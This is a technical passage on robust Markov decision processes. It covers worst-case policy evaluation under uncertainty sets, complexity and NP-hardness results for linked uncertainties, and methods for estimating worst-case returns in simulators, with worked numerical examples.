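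For a Wasserstein ball, suppose the successor worth 6 is at distance 1 from both the successor worth 0 and the one worth 10, which are at distance 2 from each other, and the adversary's allowance is 0.1. Moving probability from 10 to 0 lowers the average by 5 per unit of allowance, while moving it from 6 to 0 lowers it by 6. The adversary therefore moves 0.1 of probability from 6 to 0, which lowers the average to 7.6.

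### The dual formula for Kullback–Leibler balls

For a Kullback–Leibler ball, a direct search for the worst probabilities has as many unknowns as there are successors. Wang and colleagues use a standard result that replaces it with a search over one number, λ:

min Σ q(s′)v(s′) = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log Σ p(s′)e^(−v(s′)/λ) − λδ }.

On the left, q ranges over the ball of radius δ around the nominal probabilities p. The right-hand side is the dual form of the same problem. At λ = 0, the expression on the right means its limit as λ approaches 0, which is the lowest value among the successors possible under p.

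For the three successors above and δ = 0.05, trying a few values of λ gives the following.

| λ | Expression in braces |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6.58 |
| 10 | 7.11 |
| 11.5 | 7.12 |
| 20 | 6.93 |

The maximum is about 7.12, which is the lowest average the adversary can reach. The worst-case probabilities are proportional to p(s′)e^(−v(s′)/λ) and equal about 0.57, 0.23 and 0.20. The adversary shifts probability from the best successor to the two lower-valued ones.

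The expression has a single peak, so a simple search finds it quickly, even with thousands of successors. Stopping the search early is also safe because every λ gives a value at or below the true minimum, so a poor choice can only underestimate the policy's worst-case return.

Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, used sets of this kind and found that the robust recursion had the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion. They concluded that robustness came "at practically no extra computing cost". Their 2005 paper, *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*, also allowed non-convex sets, where a mixture of two allowed environments may fall outside the set.

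Such gaps do not change the worst-case return when the policy is fixed and the set is rectangular. An average is linear in the probabilities, so filling in the gaps leaves its minimum over the set unchanged. If the machine's breakdown risk is either 1 or 5 per cent, depending on which supplier made a part, its worst-case return is still 10.26.

### Running the machine fast or slow

Now suppose the operator could also run the machine slowly. It would earn 0.75 a step and break down less often. For a constant reward r and breakdown risk p, the Bellman equation gives

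return = r / (1 − 0.95(1 − p)).

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 1 | 0.75 |
| Nominal breakdown risk | 2% | 0.5% |
| Range of breakdown risk | 1% to 5% | 0.1% to 1% |
| Expected return in the nominal model | 14.49 | 13.70 |
| Worst-case return | 10.26 | 12.61 |

The fast policy's expected return in the nominal model is 0.79 higher than the slow policy's, but its worst-case return is 2.35 lower. Running fast earns a third more per step, but a breakdown ends all future earnings, and the probability of a breakdown at full speed could be two and a half times the best estimate.

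The ranking depends on the upper limit for the fast policy. If further tests lowered that limit from 5 per cent to 3 per cent, the policy's worst-case return would rise to 12.74 and it would rank first on both measures. The two policies have equal worst-case returns at a limit of about 3.1 per cent.

A policy can also choose at random, as when the operator tosses a coin before each step to decide between fast and slow. If the adversary can set the risk for each action separately, the analyst finds the minimum for each action and averages the two. The average reward is 0.875 and the worst average risk is 3 per cent, which gives a worst-case return of 11.15.

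The adversary may have less freedom than this. Perhaps the fast risk reaches 5 per cent only in cold weather, when the slow risk is 0.1 per cent, and in hot weather both are 1 per cent. The adversary then has to choose one kind of weather for both actions. Cold is worse for the coin-tossing policy, with an average risk of 2.55 per cent and a return of 11.79. Treating the two risks as independent would give 11.15, which is too low. Grand-Clément's version of the Bellman equation covers links like this between actions in the same state, because it takes a single minimum over all of a state's probabilities together:

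v(s) = min Σ π(s, a) Σ P(s, a, s′)(r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)).

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The sums are over actions a and next states s′, and the reward can depend on s′.

### What the method needs

Value iteration needs a finite model small enough for a computer to go through every state in every round. This is a severe limit, because a robot whose state consists of just ten sensor readings, each with ten levels, has 10¹⁰ states.

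The inner minimisation also has to be fast, because value iteration repeats it many times. In a model with 10,000 states, 149 rounds involve about 1.5 million inner problems. Kumar and colleagues compare operation counts for a model with S states and A actions where the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. Finding the worst model by general convex optimisation takes on the order of S⁴A log(1/ε) operations. For sets where a formula gives the penalty, their own method takes on the order of S²A log(1/ε), the same as for an ordinary MDP. With 100 states, general convex optimisation takes 10,000 times as many operations, ignoring constants.

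For an arbitrary non-convex set, finding the minimum for even one state can be hard, which makes the Bellman equation of little practical use. Intervals and the common kinds of ball do not have this problem.

### How hard the exact calculation is

Value iteration can approximate the worst-case return to any precision, but it may never reach the exact value. In 2026, several groups worked out how much computation the exact value requires. They use the term "robust Markov chain" for the model in which the policy is fixed and only the adversary makes choices.

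One exact method is linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities. For the machine, the unknown v must satisfy v ≤ 1 + 0.95(1 − p)v for every risk p in the range. This limits v to at most 16.81 at a risk of 1 per cent and 10.26 at 5 per cent. The worst-case return is the largest v that satisfies every inequality.

There are infinitely many such inequalities, one for each p. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) replaces them with a finite number when linear inequalities define the set for each state and action, as they do for intervals and total variation balls. The size of the resulting program grows in proportion to the number of states and to the number of inequalities per state. A computer can therefore find the exact worst-case return of a fixed deterministic policy in polynomial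 time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some power of the input size.

Finding a good policy is harder. Pérez shows that deciding whether any policy has a worst-case return above a given threshold is at least as hard as solving parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs. Whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open question. If the discount factor is fixed in advance, though, Pérez's method also finds the best policy in polynomial time.

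Policy iteration is another exact method. The analyst starts with any environment in the set and solves a system of linear equations to find the policy's exact return from each state. The analyst then switches every state to the probabilities that are worst given those returns, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. At the machine's nominal risk of 2 per cent, the return is 14.49. Switching to 5 per cent lowers it to 10.26, and the next round changes nothing. Each figure is the policy's true return in some environment in the set, so with this method stopping early gives an upper bound on the worst-case return.

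Policy iteration could in principle take a very long time, because an interval set can have exponentially many corners for the adversary to try. But Asadi and colleagues proved that it is strongly polynomial when the intervals have equal width around the nominal probabilities and the discount factor is fixed. This means the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the model, regardless of how many digits its probabilities have.

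*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to L1 balls, and so to total variation balls. For n states, the upper bound on the number of rounds grows roughly as n³, ignoring logarithmic factors, and it also rises as γ approaches 1. With 256 states, the factor in the bound that depends on γ is about 167 at γ = 0.95 and about 1,010 at γ = 0.99.

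In practice the method takes far fewer rounds than the limit allows. In exact-arithmetic tests on a grid-navigation task, an inventory problem, a machine-replacement problem and randomly generated MDPs, the number of rounds stayed in the low double digits even at 256 states, where n³ alone is almost 17 million. However, these tests also included a search for the best policy.

With other kinds of ball, the worst-case return is harder to compute exactly. An L2 ball limits the square root of the sum of squared changes in the probabilities, so square roots appear in the worst-case return. Asadi and colleagues show that comparing this return with a threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots reaches a given whole number. Whether that problem can be solved in polynomial time has been an open question since 1976. The difficulty matters only when the return is extremely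 close to the threshold. If the worst-case return is about 12.61 and the requirement is 12, for example, an analyst can use value iteration and stop once the error is below 0.6.

Some safety requirements don't involve discounted reward. For example, an operator may want to know the lowest probability, over all environments in the set, that a robot never enters a forbidden area. For the delivery robot on the icy path, the lowest probability of a delivery without a fall is 94 per cent. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that calculates such probabilities exactly for a fixed policy. The algorithm also covers requirements about what happens repeatedly, such as always returning to a charger. It applies to rectangular sets defined by linear inequalities, and the paper leaves Kullback–Leibler balls to future work.

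## Why linked uncertainties make the calculation hard

Value iteration lets the adversary pick the worst probabilities in each state independently. But one unknown quantity, such as ground friction, often affects many states. A state-by-state calculation ignores this link and can give a figure far below the true worst-case return. Computing the true figure can take impractically long.

### Rectangular sets

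For each state s, let 𝒫(s) contain every list of transition probabilities out of s that occurs in some environment in the uncertainty set 𝒫. Each list covers all the actions available in s. The set is rectangular by state, or s-rectangular, if

𝒫 = 𝒫(s₁) × 𝒫(s₂) × … × 𝒫(sₙ).

When an uncertainty set is rectangular by state, the adversary can choose any member of 𝒫(s₁), any member of 𝒫(s₂) and so on, and the combination is always an environment in the set. If the adversary can also choose separately for each action within a state, the set is rectangular by state and action, or sa-rectangular.

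A set of environments is s-rectangular if, for any two environments in it, every environment that copies the first in some states and the second in the rest is also in the set. The machine whose fast and slow breakdown risks both depend on the weather has only one working state, so its set is s-rectangular. The set is not sa-rectangular, but the Bellman equation still gives the right answer. The calculation becomes hard when uncertainties in different states are linked.

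Physical parameters usually create links between uncertainties. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pendulum whose unknown mass and rod length together determine how it moves from every position.

Statistics can create links too, even between states that have nothing physical in common. If the estimates for different states come from separate data, they are unlikely all to be wrong by the largest plausible amount in the harmful direction. A set that takes this into account can be smaller, but it is no longer rectangular. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, point out that with large samples the smallest possible confidence sets are ellipsoids that link the states. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a two-state example with a single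 budget ρ:

μ(s₁)D(s₁) + μ(s₂)D(s₂) ≤ ρ.

Here D(s) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated probabilities in state s and the adversary's, and μ(s) is the share of time spent in s. An adversary that uses the whole budget in s₁ has to leave the probabilities in s₂ at their estimated values.

### One parameter in two states

A small example in Grand-Clément's notes shows how much a link between uncertainties can matter. A run starts in state s₀ or s₁, each with probability 1/2, and only the first reward counts. The same unknown number p, from 0 to 1, affects both states.

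- In s₀, the policy takes an action that earns 1 with probability 1 − p and otherwise earns nothing. Its expected return is 1 − p.
- In s₁, the policy tosses a coin. On heads it earns nothing. On tails it takes an action that earns 1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p. Its expected return is ½(2p − 1) = p − ½.

With one shared p, the expected return is

½(1 − p) + ½(p − ½) = 0.25.

The p cancels, so the policy's expected return is 0.25 in every environment in the set, and its worst-case return is 0.25 too.

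If the adversary can set p separately in each state, it picks p = 1 in s₀ and p = 0 in s₁. The expected return is then

½(0) + ½(−½) = −0.25.

No environment in the original set has this return. The figure is a valid lower bound, but it is 0.5 below the true worst-case return, so an operator who required a return of at least 0 would reject a policy that always meets the requirement.

The gap arises because the worst value of p differs between the two states. There is no gap when the same value is worst in every state. For example, if several icy paths share one slip rate and a slip is bad on all of them, the adversary picks the highest rate on every path, even if it is allowed to pick a different rate for each. Treating the paths as independent therefore gives the exact worst-case return.

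Grand-Clément proves that the Bellman equation for finding the best policy is right for every choice of rewards, starting point and discount factor only if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular once its gaps are filled in.

### Why exact evaluation is NP-hard

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that evaluating a fixed policy over a general convex set is NP-hard. The proof starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a known NP-hard problem of deciding whether n towns joined by one-way roads have a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

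The proof turns any such map into a policy evaluation problem.

1. Each town becomes a state. The policy has nothing to decide, and the adversary chooses the probabilities of taking each road.
2. The agent starts in a home town and earns 1 whenever it is there and 0 elsewhere. The adversary therefore wants to keep it away from home.
3. The probabilities of leaving each town add up to 1, as always. The uncertainty set also requires the probabilities of entering each town, summed over all the towns the agent could come from, to add up to 1. This extra rule links the states.
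4. Under this rule the agent spends equal time, in the long run, in all the towns it can reach from home. It therefore returns home after n steps or fewer on average.
5. If it returns after exactly n steps every time, its return is 1 + γⁿ + γ²ⁿ + … = 1/(1 − γⁿ). Shorter or irregular absences give a higher return, so this is the lowest value possible.
6. A round trip through all the towns achieves this value. Conversely, any environment that achieves it is a mixture of fixed routes, by a theorem of Birkhoff's, and each of those routes must take the agent through all n towns before it comes home.

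The worst-case return is therefore 1/(1 − γⁿ) if the round trip exists and higher if it doesn't. With four towns and γ = 0.9, it is about 2.91 when the round trip exists. If the only roads join the towns in two separate pairs, the agent is home every second step and the worst-case return is about 5.26. A method that could always calculate the worst-case return quickly could therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly.

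The calculation is hard even when the uncertainty set is convex and all its constraints are linear, as they are in this proof. Without the rule about entering towns, the set would be rectangular and the calculation would be easy.

An approximate answer can also be hard to compute. Li and colleagues explain that, by a hardness theorem of Wiesemann and colleagues (2013), no algorithm can reach an error of ε in time polynomial in both the size of the model and log(1/ε), unless every NP problem has a fast solution. The best running time Li and colleagues consider realistic is polynomial in 1/ε. If the running time were proportional to 1/ε, each extra decimal place of accuracy would multiply the work by ten, whereas value iteration on a rectangular set needs only a roughly fixed number of extra rounds.

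These results concern the hardest cases, which have many linked unknowns. When there is only one shared parameter, an analyst can usually plot the return against it and find the minimum.

### Bounds from below

The usual approach is to drop the links and solve the resulting rectangular problem, in which each state's uncertainty varies independently. This gives a lower bound on the true worst-case return. The gap between them depends on how much the worst-case parameter values differ from state to state, and solving the rectangular problem doesn't show how large it is.

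An analyst can tighten the bound by using the links to narrow the probability intervals, then dropping the links. Schnitzer and colleagues do this for models such as their Mars rover, whose two radio channels have unknown reliabilities. Suppose the data show that commands get through with probability 0.8 to 0.9 at a position that uses only the first channel, and 0.5 to 0.7 at one that uses only the second. The rover has never visited a third position, which uses both channels equally. Without the links, the interval for that position would be 0 to 1. But its success probability is the average of the two reliabilities, so it must lie between 0.65 and 0.8.

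The adversary can still assume a reliable channel at one position and an unreliable one at the next, so the result remains a lower bound. Schnitzer and colleagues offer a series of such relaxations, and the tighter ones take longer to solve. All keep the statistical guarantee of the original set.

Splitting the range of the shared parameter also tightens the bound. In the two-state example, the range of p can be split at 0.5, with separate choices allowed only within the same half. In the lower half, the worst choices are p = 0.5 in s₀ and p = 0 in s₁, which give ½(0.5) + ½(−0.5) = 0. The upper half also gives 0, so the lower bound rises from −0.25 to 0. With ten equal pieces, it rises to 0.20. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parameters, and ten pieces for each of ten parameters make 10¹⁰ combinations.

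### Searches from above

A search keeps the links and looks for an environment in the set where the policy's return is low. It might start from some values of the shared parameters, calculate how the return changes with each one, and adjust them to lower the return. The lowest return it finds is at or above the true worst case.

The return can have several low points as the parameters vary, and a search that only moves downhill may stop at one that isn't the lowest. Li and colleagues propose two methods. The first adds random noise to each step so the search can escape a shallow low point. They prove it finds the global minimum but describe it as inefficient.

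The paper's second method has no noise and is faster, but it is only approximate. Its error grows with a measure of how far the set is from being rectangular. On a rectangular set with S states, it reaches any accuracy ε in a number of iterations that grows as S²/ε².

A search and a relaxation together give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case return. In the two-state example, a search immediately finds 0.25 and a relaxation split into ten pieces gives 0.20, so the worst-case return lies between 0.20 and 0.25.

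### Linked sets that stay easy

Some links don't make the calculation hard. Suppose a machine makes several products, and each product exposes it to heavy wear on a known share of steps. The breakdown risk under heavy wear is unknown but is the same for every product. In a factor model of this kind, the transition probabilities are

P(s, a) = u₁(s, a)w₁ + … + uᵣ(s, a)wᵣ,

where the weights u are known and the adversary chooses each factor w, a list of next-state probabilities, from its own set. Such sets are called r-rectangular.

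If the reward depends only on the present state and action, the same factors are worst for every state, namely those that lead to the least valuable next states. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) turns the evaluation into an MDP for the adversary, with one state per factor, that value iteration can solve to any precision. Grand-Clément shows that dropping the links would give the same worst-case return, so the relaxation is exact in this case.

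This no longer holds if the reward also depends on the next state. Grand-Clément proves that evaluation is then NP-hard even with a single factor, using a construction found with ChatGPT's help. In the construction, the worst-case return is 1/k, where k is the size of a network's largest group of nodes that are all connected to one another. Finding k is a standard NP-hard problem.

The calculation can also be tractable for sets that limit the total change across all states. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the general hardness result doesn't apply when that change is measured by an Lₚ norm, such as the L1 or L2 distance, and gives an efficient evaluation method.

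When only the rewards are uncertain, Gadot and colleagues' formula gives the exact worst case for a limit of this kind. Most of the computation is finding the policy's expected visits, which takes about as long as ordinary policy evaluation. With a limit of 1, the policy that spread its visits evenly over four state-action pairs lost 5 points. It would lose 10 if the adversary could cut every reward by the full 1 independently.

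### If the environment can change during a run

So far the adversary has had to choose one environment for the whole run. That is reasonable for a robot's weight, which stays fixed, but ice can form or melt during the run. Grand-Clément considers adversaries that choose again at every step, always from the same set, and distinguishes them by what they see before each choice.

If the adversary sees the current state, the worst-case return of a policy that depends only on that state equals the value from the s-rectangular relaxation. If it also sees the action, the worst-case return equals the value from the sa-rectangular relaxation. A relaxation can therefore give the exact worst-case return for a changing environment even when its value is too pessimistic for a fixed one. In the two-state example, an adversary that sets p after seeing the starting state can reduce the policy's return to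 −0.25, while one that has to set p beforehand can reduce it only to 0.25.

If the set is rectangular, letting the adversary change its choice during the run doesn't affect the worst-case return of such a policy. With linked sets, it can lower that return a lot, even if the adversary has to choose before it sees the current state. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, there are two states, and the agent earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. A single number λ is the chance that the next state is s₀, whichever state the agent is in now. An adversary that alternates between λ = 0 and λ = 1 can make the agent move at every step and earn nothing. If the adversary has to keep λ fixed, its best choice with γ = 0.9 and a start in s₀ is λ ≈ 0.47, and the agent still earns about 4.99.

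The difference matters especially for policies that learn during a run. In the earlier problem with one good and one bad action, the policy that tossed a coin once and then stuck with whichever action had proved good had a worst-case return of 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the policy that tossed a coin every time. If the adversary can swap the two actions after each visit, the learning policy chooses the bad action on every visit after the first and its worst-case return drops to 0.45, while the policy that tosses a coin every time still gets 2.37.

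Most real changes are more gradual. Zouitine and colleagues let the parameters move by at most L per step, as when a pendulum's rod slowly stretches. At L = 0 the parameters are fixed, and a large enough L lets them jump anywhere. For a given policy, the worst-case return never rises as L grows. Zouitine and colleagues include the current parameter values in the state, which makes the Bellman method work again but enlarges the model. With two parameters and 20 possible values for each, the model has 400 times as many states.

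The "lightning does not strike twice" model limits how many times the environment can depart from the nominal model. The adversary's state then includes the number of departures it has left. For the machine running at full speed, the return is 14.49 if the breakdown risk stays at the nominal 2 per cent and 10.26 if it is always 5 per cent. If the risk can rise to 5 per cent on only one step, the worst-case return is 14.08, and with ten such steps it is 11.78.

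## Estimating the worst case in a simulator

Neural networks often control robots that walk or grasp, turning continuous sensor readings into continuous motor commands. Value iteration can't go through every state of these systems because there are infinitely many. A tester can instead run the policy in different versions of a simulated world and record how much reward it collects in each. The usual estimate of the worst-case return is the lowest average return among the versions tested.

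### The grid procedure

1. Choose the uncertain parameters, such as friction and body mass, and a range for each.
2. Lay a grid over the ranges. Each grid point is a setting, with one value for every parameter.
3. Run the policy for many episodes at each setting. An episode is one run from start to finish.
4. Average the returns at each setting.
5. Report the lowest of these averages beside the average over all settings.

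The overall average gives every setting equal weight, so it can differ from the expected return in the nominal model.

Several later studies follow the protocol in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022). Tanabe and colleagues built 19 tasks from six machines simulated in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with one to three uncertain parameters per task. They tested ten values of each parameter, which gives 10, 100 or 1,000 settings per task, and ran 30 episodes at each setting. Evaluating one policy on a task with three parameters therefore takes 30,000 episodes.

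Tanabe and colleagues tested M2TD3, a training method that searches for the worst setting while it trains the policy. They compared it with domain randomisation, among other methods, which trains for a good average by drawing a random setting for each episode. They trained ten policies with each method on each task, found each policy's lowest average, and took the mean of those ten figures. Six of the tasks show the range of results.

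| Task | Worst case, M2TD3 | Worst case, randomisation | Average, M2TD3 | Average, randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 | 4,130 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| InvertedPendulum 1 | 822 | 318 | 966 | 932 |
| Hopper 1 | 621 | 528 | 2,680 | 2,570 |
| HumanoidStandup 1 | 93,300 | 96,800 | 108,000 | 112,000 |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | 5,270 | 6,760 | 6,000 | 8,110 |
| Small Hopper 1 | 2,880 | 3,420 | 2,960 | 3,440 |

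On InvertedPendulum 1, where a cart balances a pole of unknown mass, the two methods had similar average returns but very different worst cases. The policies trained with randomisation did well over most of the range of masses but badly when the pole was light.

Randomisation had the better average in 13 of the 19 tasks, and M2TD3 had the better worst case in 13. Randomisation had the better worst case in the other six, and in the last three rows of the table its worst case was better than those of both M2TD3 and a softer variant that gives more weight to the average. The difference on HumanoidStandup 1 is smaller than the standard error of either figure, but on Small HalfCheetah 1 it is about seven times the combined standard error. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that training for the worst case is less stable than training for the average. Finding a policy's worst-case return therefore requires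 testing that policy, because the aim of its training method doesn't determine it.

The figures in the table are means over ten policies, but an operator who deploys one policy needs the figure for that policy, which can differ a lot from the mean. For M2TD3 on InvertedPendulum 1, the standard error of 113 implies a standard deviation of about 360 between policies.

The result also depends on whether the tester averages across policies before or after taking the minimum. Suppose one policy scores 0 on ice and 100 on gravel, and another scores 100 on ice and 0 on gravel. Each has a worst-case return of 0. If the tester averages their scores first, the average is 50 on each surface, so the reported minimum is 50, which neither policy can guarantee.

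### Gaps in the grid

A grid leaves the settings between its points untested. If the return drops sharply in a narrow range of friction values and no grid point falls inside that range, the reported worst-case return is too high.

Suppose friction runs from 0.1 to 3.0, as in one of the Hopper tasks, and the tester tries ten evenly spaced values, including both ends, about 0.32 apart. A bad region a third as wide as this spacing, placed at random, has about a one in three chance of containing a tested value. With a grid over three parameters and a bad region a third of the spacing wide in each direction, the chance of containing a grid point is one in 27.

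A limit on how fast the expected return can change would also limit the error, but testers rarely know such a limit. In the friction example, every value in the range is within 0.16 of a grid point. If the expected return changed by at most 1,000 points per unit of friction, the true minimum would be at most about 160 points below the lowest expected return on the grid.

A grid can also leave gaps at the edges of the uncertainty set. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) lists the worst settings found for ten policies on HalfCheetah 2, where friction and torso mass are unknown. For all ten, the worst friction was 3.61, although the allowed range goes up to 4.0. The listed values fit a ten-point grid that starts at 0.1 and rises in steps of 0.39, ending at 3.61. If that was the grid, nobody tested the policies between 3.61 and 4.0,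 and the return may be lower there. When the worst setting lies at the edge of the tested region, the tester should check how much of the uncertainty set lies beyond it.

If the uncertainty set is finite, the tester can try every member and leave no gaps. The same study includes a small maze in which wind can blow the agent backwards. The wind parameter has only 25 possible values, and the researchers ran 300 episodes at each, so the only remaining error comes from the limited number of episodes.

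### The lowest of many noisy averages

Averaging over a limited number of episodes introduces an error in the opposite direction. The average at each setting may be too high or too low, and the tester reports the lowest average, which is likely to be one that came out too low.

Suppose a policy has an expected return of exactly 1,000 at each of 100 settings, and single episodes vary with a standard deviation of 100. The average of 30 episodes then has a standard error of

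100/√30 ≈ 18.3.

On average, the lowest of 100 independent, normally distributed sample means lies about 2.51 standard errors below the true value. The reported worst case is therefore about 954, or 46 points too low, even though no setting is worse than any other.

The error grows with the number of settings.

| Settings | 30 episodes each | 5 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 points too low | 69 points too low |
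| 100 | 46 points too low | 112 points too low |
| 1,000 | 59 points too low | 145 points too low |

A finer grid leaves smaller gaps but makes this error larger. Because of the error, worst-case figures from studies with different numbers of episodes aren't directly comparable. A policy whose returns vary more from episode to episode also loses more points. With a standard deviation of 300, it loses 137 points instead of 46.

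The lowest measured average is, on average, no higher than the lowest expected return on the grid. This is because the measured average for the setting with the lowest expected return is unbiased, and the minimum over all settings is at or below it. The underestimate is largest when many settings are about equally bad. If one setting is 100 points worse than all the others, it will almost always have the lowest measured average, and the error nearly disappears.

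The error falls slowly as episodes are added. With 100 settings, going from 30 to 300 episodes per setting takes ten times as much simulation and cuts the error from 46 points to about 14.

Testing the chosen setting again takes less computation. The tester uses the first round only to pick the setting with the lowest average, then runs fresh episodes there and reports only their average. Because the fresh episodes played no part in the choice, their average is an unbiased estimate of the expected return at that setting. In the example, it will be about 1,000 instead of 954. With 1,000 fresh episodes, its standard error is about 3.2, and the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the policy's expected return at that setting is at most about 5 points above the new average. The same upper limit holds for the true worst-case return.

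Noise may also lead the tester to pick the wrong setting in the first round. Running more episodes at, say, the ten settings with the lowest average returns before choosing one reduces this risk. The final figure still has to come from episodes that played no part in the choice. Repeating the final test several times and keeping the lowest result would again tend to make the figure too low.

Retesting corrects the error from noise but not the error from gaps in the grid. Without retesting, the two errors may partly cancel, but the tester can't tell by how much.

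### Searching for the worst setting

Ten values for each of six parameters give a million settings, and running 30 episodes at each would take 30 million episodes. An optimiser uses earlier results to select the next settings to test, so it can concentrate on regions where the return is low.

Zouitine and colleagues trained a policy, used an optimiser called CMA-ES to search for the setting where that policy did worst, trained another policy there and repeated the process. CMA-ES tests a batch of random settings to find which give the lowest returns. It then draws the next batch mostly from around those settings and adjusts how widely the batch is spread. The search used six batches of 100 settings, or 600 in total, compared with 100 for a two-parameter grid and 1,000 for a three-parameter one.

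The researchers also ran their method with a plain grid search instead of CMA-ES. They tested both versions on 11 tasks with the parameter ranges that Tanabe and colleagues used. They scaled the worst-case scores so that 0 is the score of TD3, a standard method trained only in the nominal environment, and 1 is the score of M2TD3.

| | With grid search | With CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over 11 tasks | 2.04 ± 0.11 | 1.88 ± 0.26 |
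| Hopper 2 | 6.52 ± 0.01 | 6.34 ± 0.11 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 1.13 ± 0.02 | 0.75 ± 0.28 |
| Ant 2 | 0.27 ± 0.36 | −0.27 ± 0.44 |
| Ant 3 | 0.28 ± 0.24 | 0.43 ± 0.68 |

The version with grid search scored higher in nine tasks and lower only in Ant 3, where the results were too noisy to separate the two. The researchers suspect that the Ant results are poor because the allowed range includes an almost weightless robot, whose chaotic movement makes training very noisy. The optimiser also scored each setting with a single episode, so a setting could look bad by chance.

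This comparison shows that CMA-ES was nearly as useful as a grid during training. It does not directly show which search finds lower returns for a given policy, because the two versions produced different policies and the researchers scored all of them on a grid. To find out, a tester would run both searches on the same policy and retest the worst setting from each with fresh episodes.

An optimiser can still stop at a low point that isn't the lowest. M2TD3 reduces this risk by tracking several candidates for the worst setting at once. It replaces a candidate with a random setting if that candidate comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. On InvertedPendulum 1, the policies' worst-case return averaged 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. The standard errors were around 100, so only the difference between one and ten is reasonably clear. These results come from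 training, but in testing too, a search that starts from several places is less likely to miss the worst region.

A tester can combine both methods by first running the policy on a coarse grid that spans the uncertainty set, including its corners, and then starting an optimiser from the grid points with the lowest returns.

### What a random sample guarantees

A grid or an optimiser gives an upper estimate of the worst-case return but doesn't show how many worse environments remain. A random sample can put an upper bound on their share. If a tester draws 299 environments at random and measures the policy's expected return in each, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of environments have a lower expected return than the lowest one measured.

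The claim is false only if more than 1 per cent of environments are worse than the lowest one in the sample. In that case, every draw must have missed the worst 1 per cent. A single draw misses them with probability 0.99, so 299 independent draws all miss them with probability

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495,

which is just under 5 per cent. With 298 draws, it is just over. In general, to be confident at level 1 − δ that at most a share ε of environments do worse, the tester needs

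N ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε)

draws. At 95 per cent confidence, a share of 10 per cent takes 29 draws and a share of 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. The number of uncertain parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so 299 draws are enough for two parameters or for 200.

The guarantee has several conditions.

- The draws must be independent and come from a stated probability distribution over the environments. The 1 per cent refers to that distribution. If the tester draws friction evenly between 0.1 and 3.0 but most real floors are near 0.1, far more than 1 per cent of real floors could be worse than the lowest result.
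- The policy must be fixed before the draws. If the tester tries 50 policies on the same 299 environments and keeps the one with the best minimum, the calculation no longer holds for that policy.
- The expected return in each sampled environment must be exact.

Real tests don't meet the last condition, but a small correction is enough. The lowest measured average can't exceed the measured average of the truly worst environment in the sample, so it can be too high only if that environment had a lucky set of episodes. Suppose the tester allows a 2.5 per cent chance of this and a 2.5 per cent chance that the draws miss the worst 1 per cent. The sample then has to grow to 368 environments, and the tester subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the lowest average. With a standard deviation of 100 and 30 episodes per environment, this lowers the figure by about 36 points.

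Even if all the conditions hold, the guarantee doesn't bound the minimum. If the lowest return in the sample is 600, the remaining 1 per cent of environments could still include one where the policy's expected return is −10,000.

Random draws are especially likely to miss the corners of an uncertainty set. Suppose a robot fails only when three independent parameters are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. That corner makes up 0.1 per cent of the set, and 299 uniform random draws have a 74 per cent chance of missing it. A grid that includes the end points of each range always tests the exact corner. A tester can run a search to find how bad the worst setting is and a random sample to estimate how common bad settings are.

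### Standard test suites

Worst-case figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same ranges and settings. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides a standard set of both. The suite contains the six MuJoCo machines from Tanabe and colleagues' study, with fixed ranges for one, two or three parameters each. A built-in function turns each range into a standard list of grid settings. The suite also includes tasks where the uncertain quantities are forces pushing on parts of the robot.

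The ranges make comparisons possible but don't describe any particular robot. In one Ant task, the mass of a front leg is 0.04 in the nominal model and can be as high as 3.0, 75 times as much. An operator who knows the real leg can't be that heavy should use a narrower range.

Zouitine and colleagues tested five training methods on the three-parameter tasks, with ten training runs per method and five episodes per run at each setting. Randomisation had a mean worst-case score of 0.52 on a scale where TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. In HumanoidStandup, M2TD3's score of 1.0 had a spread of 3.32, more than three times its lead over TD3. The researchers acknowledge that the variation in many tasks is too large for statistical conclusions.

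Relative scores like these do not show how well a policy performs in absolute terms either, so a safety judgement needs the raw return. On Hopper 2, M2TD3's score of 1 corresponds to a worst-case return of 533, while the incremental search method with a grid reached 3,358.

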